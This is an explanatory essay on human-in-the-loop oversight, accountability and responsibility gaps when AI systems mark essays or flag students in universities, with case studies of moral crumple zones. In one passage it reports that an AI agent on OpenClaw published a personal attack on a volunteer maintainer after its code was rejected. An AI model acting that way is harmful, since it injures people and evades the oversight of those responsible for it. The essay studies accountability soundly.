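# Human-in-the-Loop Oversight and Accountability for AI Outputs in University Governance

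## What does accountability require, and what is a human in the loop meant to add?

Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Universities rely on it when they use software to propose marks, score applications, flag suspected misconduct or identify students who may be about to drop out. They promise that a member of staff makes the decision and remains responsible for it. For the person affected, the most important part of this promise is accountability, which requires someone to explain and justify the decision to a body that can question them, judge their answer and act on it.

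Suppose a second-year student submits a history essay. An AI system compares it with the marking criteria and proposes a mark of 58, along with a paragraph of feedback. The lecturer looks at the screen and signs off the mark. It is two marks short of an upper second in most British degrees, so the student appeals, and a panel asks the lecturer why the essay received a 58.

Similar questions arise beyond marking. Smith, in *AI has moved into universities' engine room*, an opinion piece for Times Higher Education, describes a typical British university where the application system may already filter and score candidates, text-matching and AI-detection tools screen essays, and dashboards sort students into low, medium and high risk. Smith asks who is responsible when a plagiarism detector produces a false match, the software provider, the central team that set the thresholds, or the academic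 told to use their own judgement. A wrong misconduct flag can start a formal process against a student, while a wrong at-risk flag may lead to an unnecessary welfare call. If the system misses a student who is at risk, no one calls, and there is often no decision to appeal. In admissions, *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) points to algorithms that predicted applicants' exam grades and particularly harmed high-achieving students from disadvantaged backgrounds.

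### Who counts as being in the loop

The usual distinction is based on what happens if the person does nothing. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020), a review of the research literature, describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system makes a suggestion and nothing happens until someone consents, so the student's mark of 58 would wait for the lecturer's signature. With a human on the loop, the system carries on unless its supervisor stops it, so the mark would go out on Friday at noon unless the lecturer intervened. With a human out of the loop, nobody oversees the system, so the mark would go out without review.

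Other writers define the categories differently. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm as in the loop, including some people whom others would describe as on the loop. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify human involvement by what the person can do to the output, using categories borrowed from computability theory. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only halt the machine or let it proceed. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work and then leaves the last real choice to the person. In "involved interaction", the two pass the task back and forth, and the person's answers shape each next step. Their example is a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or work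 out the journey with the driver from the beginning.

A lecturer who can only approve or return the essay's mark satisfies the consent test, because no mark is released without his approval. Under Chiodo and colleagues' classification, however, he is only a trivial monitor. If he can change the 58 to a 64, the arrangement becomes endpoint action. If he reads the essay, tells the system which criteria to reconsider and challenges its response, it becomes involved interaction.

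Crootof and colleagues deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition of a human in the loop, so a lecturer could qualify without reading the essay. They do this to study the many laws that add people to decisions without ensuring they can do the job. Other definitions, including some in their own earlier work, exclude anyone who merely rubber-stamps. Oversight is nominal when human review exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the result. It is meaningful when the reviewer can understand, judge and change the result, and does so where needed. Chiodo and colleagues cite conditions from Sterz and others that come close to this meaningful kind. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want the oversight to achieve its purpose. A lecturer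 marking ninety essays in one afternoon might meet all these conditions for the first dozen but few of them by the last.

### Four questions about one mark

The natural question about a bad mark, "Whose fault was it?", combines four questions with different answers. Suppose the panel finds that a software update had begun to penalise essays with long quotations.

The company that wrote the update, the department that switched the system on, and the lecturer who signed all helped cause the outcome. Blame is narrower than causation, because it depends on whether the lecturer knew about the problem or should have noticed it, and could have done anything about it. Legal liability depends on the law, and can fall on the university as a legal person even if no individual did anything blameworthy. The remaining question is who must answer for the mark by giving the reasons for it. This obligation,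 called answerability, applies whether or not anyone is to blame, and even if the 58 was right.

A student may plainly have suffered a wrong even though nobody meets the conditions for blame, a situation that philosophers call a responsibility gap. Somebody can still owe her an explanation. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), having suffered harm through someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to give a person standing to demand one. Such harm should not also be required, because a student who appeals is usually trying to find out whether anyone did something wrong, and she can hardly prove it before she is allowed to ask.

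### Bovens's account, step by step

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, developed the standard account of accountability to assess whether European Union institutions were accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and its verdict can have consequences for the actor. If any of these elements is missing, there is no accountability in Bovens's sense.

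The actor is whoever owes the account. In the essay case the obvious candidate is the lecturer, since his name is on the mark. But a committee bought the system, somebody configured it, and an examination board may have confirmed the result. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to find anyone responsible for it, which is known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. The panel could treat the university itself as the actor. It could question the dean and leave the dean to question the people below. It could pick any member of the department to answer for all of them, which Bovens thinks is hard to reconcile with ordinary moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies. Or it could judge each person by their actual contribution. He considers this last approach far more adequate morally, though it is presumably also the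 most work.

The forum is the person or body to whom the actor owes the account, here the appeal panel. It need not be the actor's boss. Courts and professional bodies, for example, judge people to whom they never delegated anything. An actor can also face several forums at once. A court would ask whether the university acted lawfully, while fellow historians would ask whether the essay deserved a 58, and an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the other. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes.

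The lecturer must then have a duty, formal or informal, to explain his conduct to the panel rather than to the world in general. A printout of the system's scores gives the panel some information about the system, but the panel also needs to know what the lecturer did when the 58 appeared on his screen. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that under Bovens's model any record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum. A note in the lecturer's own words about the essay's argument would do that, as would a log showing that he had the script open for forty seconds, although the log would reflect badly on him.

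The panel then asks whether he read the essay before or after he saw the proposed mark, and whether he had changed any of the system's marks that term. Bovens links this stage to the word "answerability". A written statement doesn't satisfy it if the panel can't ask follow-up questions.

The panel then passes judgement, and consequences may follow. Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates answering to a forum from handing over information voluntarily. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but can still be very effective at getting things put right. A forum may block or amend a decision, or leave enforcement to another body. For the essay, consequences might mean a fresh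 mark from a second reader, an order to recheck the whole cohort, or a reprimand.

Several things universities call accountability fall outside this definition. Publishing an AI policy is transparency, which gives a forum information but doesn't create one. Consulting student representatives before buying the system is participation, which comes before the conduct that somebody will have to justify. Limiting how far the system may depart from last year's average is control. All of these may be good ideas, but even with all of them in place, the student might still have nobody to put her question to.

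Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, later explained why people misunderstand each other when they discuss accountability. Some use the word for a virtue. They call officials accountable to praise them for being open, fair and responsive, and they see a shortage of accountability in officials' bad behaviour. Others mean a mechanism, the relationship between actor and forum just described. For them, a shortage means that there is no forum, or that the forum has no power to get answers. The word's pleasant associations make the first use tempting. Bovens cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which 50 to 70 titles in each two-year term contained the word "accountability", though most of the bills barely mentioned it again.

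Accountability as a virtue can exist without accountability as a mechanism, and vice versa. A conscientious lecturer who reads every script closely has the virtue even if the appeal rules don't let the panel ask about the AI system, and a careless lecturer may work under an excellent panel. When a university says that its staff "remain accountable" for AI-assisted marks, it is worth checking which it means, because the student can only use the mechanism.

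### When the decision runs through an algorithm

Bovens was writing about officials and agencies, but Wieringa applied his definition of accountability to research on algorithms. Wieringa's review collected 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018 and sorted the 93 most important by their treatment of actor, forum, relationship, account and consequences. It divides actors into decision-makers, developers and users. Decision-makers choose the system and settle matters such as the acceptable error rate. Developers build value judgements into it, sometimes without noticing, and users work with the result. The lecturer is a user, and he cannot explain why the university thought the system good enough to mark history essays, because he didn't make that decision. According to several works in the review, the more choices a developer withholds from users, the more the developer has to answer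 for. If the lecturer cannot see or change the weight the system gives to structure over argument, whoever set that weight has to do some of the explaining.

Wieringa defines algorithmic accountability as a networked account, in which several actors answer to several forums for different stages of a system's life, from the first plans to its use. She also insists that showing how a system works does not justify it. A university with a fully transparent marking system would still have to explain why it wanted one. The forum must also be able to understand the explanation, and an appeal panel of historians and administrators may struggle with a technical one.

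Busuioc concentrates on "mixed" decisions, where an algorithm informs a human who decides, so her analysis is the closest fit to the essay. She argues that the actors in these cases are still human. A forum has to examine both how the system reached its output and what part that output played in the person's decision. She traces accountability through three phases (information, explanation and consequences) and finds that problems in the first carry over to the others. Information may be missing because the model is too complex for anyone to trace, or because the vendor treats its workings as a trade secret. The person who relied on the output then has no reasons to offer, and the people affected cannot contest the decision, so errors go uncorrected and nobody learns from them.

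In her starkest example, a Wisconsin judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five of supervision. Neither the court nor the defendant knew how the tool had produced the score, because the company kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that using the score did not violate his right to due process.

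A marking system built on a current language model looks better than that, since it will write out reasons for the 58 on request. But Busuioc's caution about explanations still seems to apply, at least in part. She objected that when a separate program explains an opaque model after the fact, its explanations are approximations that may rely on different factors from the ones the model used. Fluent feedback on an essay could have the same defect. If the lecturer reads it to the panel as his own reasons, the panel learns little about why the system produced a 58 and nothing about why he agreed.

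He can also answer by defending the mark as a historian, if he read the essay himself and formed a view of it. The inner workings of the model then matter much less, though the panel might still wonder how far the number on the screen influenced him. If he simply relied on the system, he can explain the mark no better than he can explain the system. Busuioc warns that a reviewer in that position risks becoming a "hollow check". In her view, public bodies still cannot outsource the duty to give reasons. The managers who buy a system must choose one that their staff can understand and train them to use it, and the individual decision-maker remains responsible for the outcome.

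### Why institutions add a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why policymakers put a person in the loop, and these apply fairly easily to universities. The most familiar is correction. A lecturer might catch a plain error, make allowance for an unusual essay not covered by the criteria, or notice that the system marks down students writing in a second language. As a warning, they cite Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when somebody had reviewed them. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

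Other reasons for including a person have less to do with accuracy. A person can keep things going when the system fails, or stop it in an emergency. A person also slows the process down, which may be intended, but conflicts with the university's aim if it bought the system to return marks faster. Staff can help students make sense of what the system produces. There is also an argument from dignity that a student who has spent weeks on an essay should have a human reader. Sometimes the human is there to show that the institution has done something, to represent human values in a general way, or to preserve a job. The same lecturer may fill several of these roles at once, and the people who assign the lecturer rarely say which ones they intend.

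Two of the nine roles bear directly on the appeal. In the accountability role, as Crootof and colleagues define it, the human is there to be held liable or censured, which is much less than Bovens meant by accountability. A lecturer who is censured for a 58 that he had little power to change and cannot explain is in what has become known as a moral crumple zone. The justificatory role, in which the human makes a decision more legitimate by giving reasons for it, is much closer to what the student asked for.

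## Is there a responsibility gap when an AI system shapes a decision?

Suppose the lecturer tells the appeal panel that he did not know the software update had made the system penalise long quotations, and the panel believes him. The vendor's engineers explain that they were trying to improve something else. The committee that bought the system points to good results in its trial. Each excuse sounds reasonable, and once the panel has accepted all three, it can blame nobody for the student's wrong mark. Philosophers disagree about whether AI makes such cases unavoidable and, if it does, how much they matter.

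### Matthias's argument

The debate goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. With an ordinary machine, the answer is fairly clear. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results when running it as instructed. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a householder is responsible if a candle burns the house down, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes. Learning machines upset this arrangement, and the argument is roughly as follows.

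1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. In a growing number of settings no human expert can supervise the machine as it runs, because it has better information, works too fast or would cost too much to watch.
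4. For some of what these machines do, therefore, no human being is responsible.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, so it cannot escape the gap by refusing to use them.

In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually perform well on average, but could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later book chapter, treats the two men as the main defenders of the responsibility gap.

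The second premise fits the essay only in part, because the fault was hard but not impossible to foresee. A marking system built on a language model may well stay the same until its vendor changes it, as the vendor did here, and somebody could have run a few hundred old essays through the new version first. But Matthias also points out that nobody can inspect what a neural network has learned. People can only give it test cases and check the output, and a test set with few long quotations would have missed the fault.

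The third premise matters more for universities because of a footnote about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Matthias considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects this as the "trivial solution." He says the program exists because there is no expert, and if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine.

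He rejected having a human in the loop. Universities do have the experts, since a lecturer can mark a history essay without any software, but the objection still applies because supervision takes time. If the lecturer reads all ninety essays as closely as he did before, the university saves little of his time. If he doesn't, he is hardly supervising the system well enough to be responsible for its marks. The system might draft feedback or catch slips while he does the marking, but the large savings wouldn't usually come from that.

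### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term "the responsibility gap" conflates at least four problems with different causes. Matthias described a gap in culpability. The others concern moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

A culpability gap opens when people have contributed to a wrong but all have a legitimate excuse, because none of them intended it, foresaw it or could control it. The panel seems to have found such a gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about it for partly practical reasons. People who can count on an excuse have less incentive to take care, victims are less likely to get compensation, and people who are angry but have no proper target may blame a scapegoat.

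Still, a responsibility gap exists only to the extent that the people involved have valid excuses. In their view, a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision, even if she could not foresee the particular crash. They are more hesitant to hold developers culpable, because developers have less power over the decision to deploy. A university manager who let the marking system go live knowing that the vendor could alter it without notice is in much the same position as the manager who deployed the car.

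Moral accountability is the everyday practice of explaining your decisions to people who ask about them. The paper's example is a doctor who uses an AI diagnosis and cannot explain it to her patient. In the essay case, the student might ask the lecturer what was wrong with her argument. If he relied on the AI's output, he can't tell her, even if the 58 was right. A culpability gap arises only when something has gone wrong, but an accountability gap could arise for every mark in the batch, even if all of them were correct.

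Public accountability is the relationship between actor and forum that Bovens described, applied to public bodies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw here on research into government offices, where discretion has moved from case workers who met citizens to the IT specialists and data analysts who build the systems, often in private companies. The obstacles to accountability are organisational and legal as well as technical. The panel can call the lecturer, but the engineer who decided how heavily quotations should count works for another employer, whose contract may allow it to say nothing. The panel could therefore follow its procedure and still question someone who did not make the relevant decision.

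Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to see that a system does no harm. The gap appears when the people around the system don't recognise that duty, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. An IT team that treats the update as routine maintenance doesn't recognise the duty. The lecturer may know that he should read every script but be unable or unmotivated to do so with ninety to finish by Friday. This gap exists before anyone receives a wrong mark. It probably also causes some of the other responsibility gaps, because when nobody thought a check was their job, everyone has an excuse afterwards.

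### Many hands, with or without AI

All of this could happen without machine learning. Suppose the history department calculates final marks on a spreadsheet. An administrator who has since left entered the wrong weighting, colleagues copied the file from year to year, and the examination board approved the totals without checking the formulas. A student who should have received 61 gets 58. The panel would hear much the same excuses, even though anyone could have inspected every cell.

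This is the problem of many hands, and *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is its classic treatment. Thompson thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to hold individuals responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

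In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson takes a strict view of the excuses that officials offer, most of which would be familiar in a university. The lecturer might say that if he had not signed the marks, a colleague would have. But that would excuse the colleague too, and then the next one, until nobody is responsible. A dean might plead ignorance of the quotation problem. Thompson replies that she is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she did not foresee the specific one.

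*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out a well-known problem, which is that computer systems often pick up bias from records of biased human decisions. A university that bought a system trained on old marks could hardly claim to be surprised if the system repeated the original markers' prejudices.

Another excuse is "I had no choice", which usually means that all the choices were unpleasant. The lecturer could have told his head of department that he couldn't check ninety scripts by Friday. That might be risky for someone on a temporary contract, and because Thompson allows for degrees of responsibility, the risk can reduce the lecturer's share without removing it.

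Even so, he accepts that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. In those cases he looks at the organisation's design instead of the outcome, and holds responsible those who had the knowledge and power to fix a faulty process but did not. Braham and van Hees (2009), by contrast, think philosophers are too quick to declare a shortfall in individual responsibility, mainly because of the method they use to look for it (*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*).

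The sign-off procedure can itself create a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count someone as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. If the lecturer can change the 58 on his own, he is responsible for leaving it. Now suppose that, as a precaution, the university allows a change only if the lecturer requests it and a moderator then agrees. If the lecturer makes no request, the mark stands, and by this definition neither of them is responsible. The lecturer could not have guaranteed a change, since the moderator might have refused, and the moderator had no request to approve. Jiang and Naumov give the example of clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor.

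The definition is strict, since most people would probably say that a lecturer who never asked bears some responsibility for the result. It also leaves out whether he could have known that the mark was wrong, which was half of Matthias's point. But it shows that an extra signature, added as a safeguard, can make it harder for the student to find someone to answer her.

Software adds its own obstacles to accountability. Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, revisits them. The first is the problem of many hands. The second is treating bugs as inevitable, so that the vendor apologises for the quotation penalty as if no one could have prevented it. The third is blaming the computer, as when a department tells the student that "the system" gave her a 58. The fourth is that companies own software without accepting liability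 for it, as when the vendor collects its licence fee under terms that disclaim responsibility for the marks.

All four gaps existed before the current generation of AI, and the spreadsheet could create any of them if the department had bought it from a supplier. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes an old problem worse by adding people to the chain and making the system harder to predict and explain.

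### The case for not worrying

Human markers have always given some essays a 58 when they deserved a 61. A conscientious lecturer can make this mistake at the end of a long day without being to blame, and people don't usually call it a responsibility gap. A sceptic can reasonably ask why the same error should become a philosophical problem when software makes it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that pessimists need to say more clearly when these gaps occur and explain why anyone should be troubled by them. Daniel Tigard went further in 2021 and denied that technology creates a responsibility gap at all. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes his alternative as forward-looking, corrective responsibility. Applied to the essay, that would mean asking who should correct the mark and stop the fault recurring, and the panel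 can settle both without first deciding who was to blame.

The philosophers Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, argue that some responsibility gaps can be tolerated. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, if the builders took all reasonable precautions and nobody could reasonably have prevented the accident. The same could hold for AI, provided that its failure rate is as low as the technology allows and that it reduces the risk to each person as well as the total risk. A marking system that was more accurate on average would still fail this test if it increased the risk of error for students who quote at length.

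Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that "reasonable precautions" assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as due care. Engineers have had a long time to work this out for bridges, but nobody has an equally settled standard for AI. If technical experts alone set the threshold, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect, while better-informed outsiders would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that courts have been moving away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what counts as medical negligence, partly for this reason.

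Tired lecturers mark some essays too high and others too low, whereas one update to an AI marking system can lower the marks of every quotation-heavy essay in the cohort at once. A check is more likely to find such a uniform error, but the error does more harm if it goes unnoticed.

The sceptics therefore have a good case about blame. If the university has tested the system properly, monitors it and corrects the marks it gets wrong, an occasional error that is no one's fault seems tolerable. But the comparison with human error works against the sceptics when the student asks for reasons, because the tired lecturer could still tell her what he thought of her essay.

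### Answering without being to blame

A common reply to the responsibility gap appeals to answerability, which doesn't depend on blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that several writers, including Nissenbaum, have tried to turn attention back to answerability. If the panel asks the lecturer only for reasons, his ignorance of the update is no longer a complete defence, because he can still say what he did when the 58 appeared and what he thinks of the essay now.

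This removes the step in Matthias's argument from "nobody is to blame" to "nobody is responsible". But it requires the person who answers to have had reasons for the decision, and a duty to give reasons cannot supply a lecturer with reasons he never had. He can read the essay before the hearing and form a view then, which may be useful to the student, but that would be a new judgement and would not explain the original one.

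Goetze offers a different solution, which Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise as vicarious responsibility through "moral entanglement". Vicarious responsibility is responsibility for what someone or something else has done, because of one's connection with it. A university is closely connected with its marking system because it chose the system, told staff to use it and issued the mark in its own name. The university could therefore owe the student an apology and a remedy even if every employee behaved well.

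Vicarious responsibility works less well further down the organisation. If the connection is a signature, the lecturer is the most visibly entangled person, and vicarious responsibility could push him into the moral crumple zone. It also does not guarantee an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related complaint about legal schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault. Because these schemes settle who pays, they may leave everyone with little reason to find out what happened or to prevent it next time.

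### What AI professionals say

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They say earlier researchers mostly treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

They searched one database in March 2026 and found 472 publications. After screening these and following up citations, they analysed 15. They then reanalysed 27 interviews from an earlier project on AI accountability, with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical specialists. From these they drew up 20 conditions of unaccountability in nine categories, each with a diagnostic question. Finally, they tried the questions on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

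The interviews and the literature emphasised different problems. Opacity was the most frequent theme in the publications, with 54 coded passages against 16 in the interviews. The professionals interviewed talked more about unclear or conflicting rules, with 38 passages against 18 in the publications. Twenty interview passages concerned people who didn't know about the standards for their own work or had no contact with those standards, a problem none of the 15 publications raised. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the counts measure how much material supports each theme, not how common the problem is. Still, a university with a published AI policy might want to check whether its lecturers have read it.

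Several conditions also reinforced one another. Long supply chains made systems harder to trace and gave each company someone else to blame. One machine-learning engineer imagined a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component". Only three passages in each set covered the condition closest to nominal oversight, in which the person formally responsible has no authority to intervene, so the study offers little evidence about how often this happens.

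In the OpenClaw case they found 17 of the 20 conditions. An agent running on OpenClaw had published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library after its proposed code was rejected, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it. A university's situation is very different, because everybody knows who switched on the marking system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, was one of the three conditions they did not detect, because OpenClaw's design takes the human out of the loop. A marking system with a compulsory sign-off might well show the opposite pattern.

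The study's original interview questions were not about unaccountability, its sample was not designed to represent universities, and one researcher coded all the interviews, although the team reviewed the codes together. More importantly, "regardless of effort" holds only while the arrangement stays as it is. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a continuum. At one end, an organisation that has spread responsibility too thinly can fix this by allocating it clearly. At the other, no reform will help, because the AI system lacks the capacities that accountability requires.

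It matters little to the student whether a marking system can feel remorse. A computer science professor compared AI in an interview to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog. The analogy seems about right for a university, and it is close to Goetze's position.

### When the university could have declined

Matthias's argument depends on his fifth premise, that society cannot do without learning machines. His examples were planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis, which he thought no simpler program could handle. Lecturers, however, marked history essays before the system arrived, and a university that buys one has decided that the savings or faster feedback are worth the risk. It may have been short of money, but Thompson's reply to "I had no choice" applies to institutions as well.

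Most of the culpability gap therefore closes. If the university knew, or should have known, that updates could shift marks unpredictably, it was at fault for deploying the system without checking the updates, and the people who made that decision share the fault according to their knowledge and power. The lecturer can have a good excuse even when they do not. A small gap remains where the university took every sensible precaution and an error got through anyway. The sceptics are right that people already tolerate such errors in human marking.

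The public accountability gap can remain, but largely because of the university's own choices. The university could have refused a contract that kept the vendor's methods secret, or required the vendor to answer an appeal panel's questions. If it did neither, the panel may be unable to find out why the system produced a 58. The university can't use the vendor's secrecy as an excuse, because it accepted the contract's terms when it bought the system.

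Moral accountability is harder to restore. The university should answer for using the system because it was free to decline it, but this still leaves the lecturer without reasons for a particular mark. Someone has to have read and judged each essay. The gap remains wherever the reviewer merely accepts the output, however carefully the university chose the software.

The gap in active responsibility also remains, and the promise of human review may even widen it. The IT team can assume that lecturers will catch bad marks, while the lecturers assume that somebody tested the update. Both groups can keep assuming this until the university decides who checks what and gives those people time to do it, which became its duty when it chose to deploy the system.

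## How does a human supervisor come to take the blame for a system?

If the IT team and the lecturers each assume that the other is doing the checking, a wrong mark can reach the student with only the lecturer's name on it. The lecturer may have had four minutes for the student's essay and not known that the vendor had updated the system. But his signature is the easiest part of the process for an appeal panel to find.

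*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the supervisor's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology. People continue to see the machine as sound and the operator as its faulty part. The operator may be partly at fault, but Elish claims that the blame falls on someone who had limited control over what the system did, while people with as much control or more escape notice.

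Elish uses the concept to describe what tends to happen once there is a gap in accountability. After an accident, people seem to need a culprit, and the operator is the closest person to blame. She thinks this is more than ordinary scapegoating because nobody has to plan it. The design of the job, the rules about who is in charge and the way journalists cover accidents can together produce it. To explain why the gaps arise in the first place, she refers to Nissenbaum's four barriers, including the problem of many hands.

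### Three Mile Island

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that cooled the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes should have replaced the water, but somebody had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier.

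The operators in the control room could see very little of this. No indicator showed that the backup valves were closed. No gauge directly showed the level of the cooling water, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. With alarms going off, they concluded that the system had too much water and switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

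Elish doesn't deny that switching off the pumps was a serious mistake. But the operators were looking at wrong readings, and other people had made that possible. The designers had built a control room that gave a poor picture of the plant. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks but chose not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

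The operators came to be blamed through press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Within two weeks, a front-page Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. An Associated Press story on the regulator's report opened by saying that operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. The presidential commission that investigated the accident was more careful. It described systemic problems and recommended more attention to how people interact with control panels, but the opening pages of its report still said that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, "except for human failures".

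### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 is a harder case than Three Mile Island because its pilots had better information than the plant's operators. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without airspeed readings, so the flight computers handed control to the pilots and turned off the protections that normally stop them from stalling the aircraft. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded.

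The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to do it. Several features of the aircraft made this harder. Its two control sticks were not linked, so when one pilot pushed forward and the other pulled back, neither could feel what the other was doing. Later the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

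The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers in Airbus cockpits, where pilots monitor the automation more than they fly. Elish cites decades of research showing that people in such jobs lose skill and attention, and that they are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Working with the automation had therefore left the pilots least prepared for the task they were needed to do.

Elish attributes the blame placed on the pilots of Air France Flight 447 partly to the rules. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it, however much of the flying the computers do. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot on Flight 447 did so, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could officially have failed.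 The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback the pilots received and their training. But American news reports led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the sensors' icing problem and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

In 2023, after Elish wrote about the case, a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal on 21 May 2026 and fined each company the maximum of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies had blamed pilot error. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible",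 and that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots' actions took place. Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* adds that the court pointed to known risks that nobody had dealt with in time, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, DW reported.

A moral crumple zone need not be permanent. A court with plenty of time and the power to summon the companies moved the blame almost entirely from the pilots to the institutions, although this took seventeen years.

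### The Uber driver

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver's job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Within days the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving.

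Elish's article appeared before the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that she was charged with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez's failure to monitor the road was the main cause of the crash, and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers contributed to it.

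This case fits the idea less neatly than the other two. The authorities said Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, while her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. If the authorities were right, she deserved a good deal of blame. But Uber had switched off a safety feature and relied on one person to stay alert through uneventful hours. She was the only party criminally charged.

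### The case where the machine took the blame

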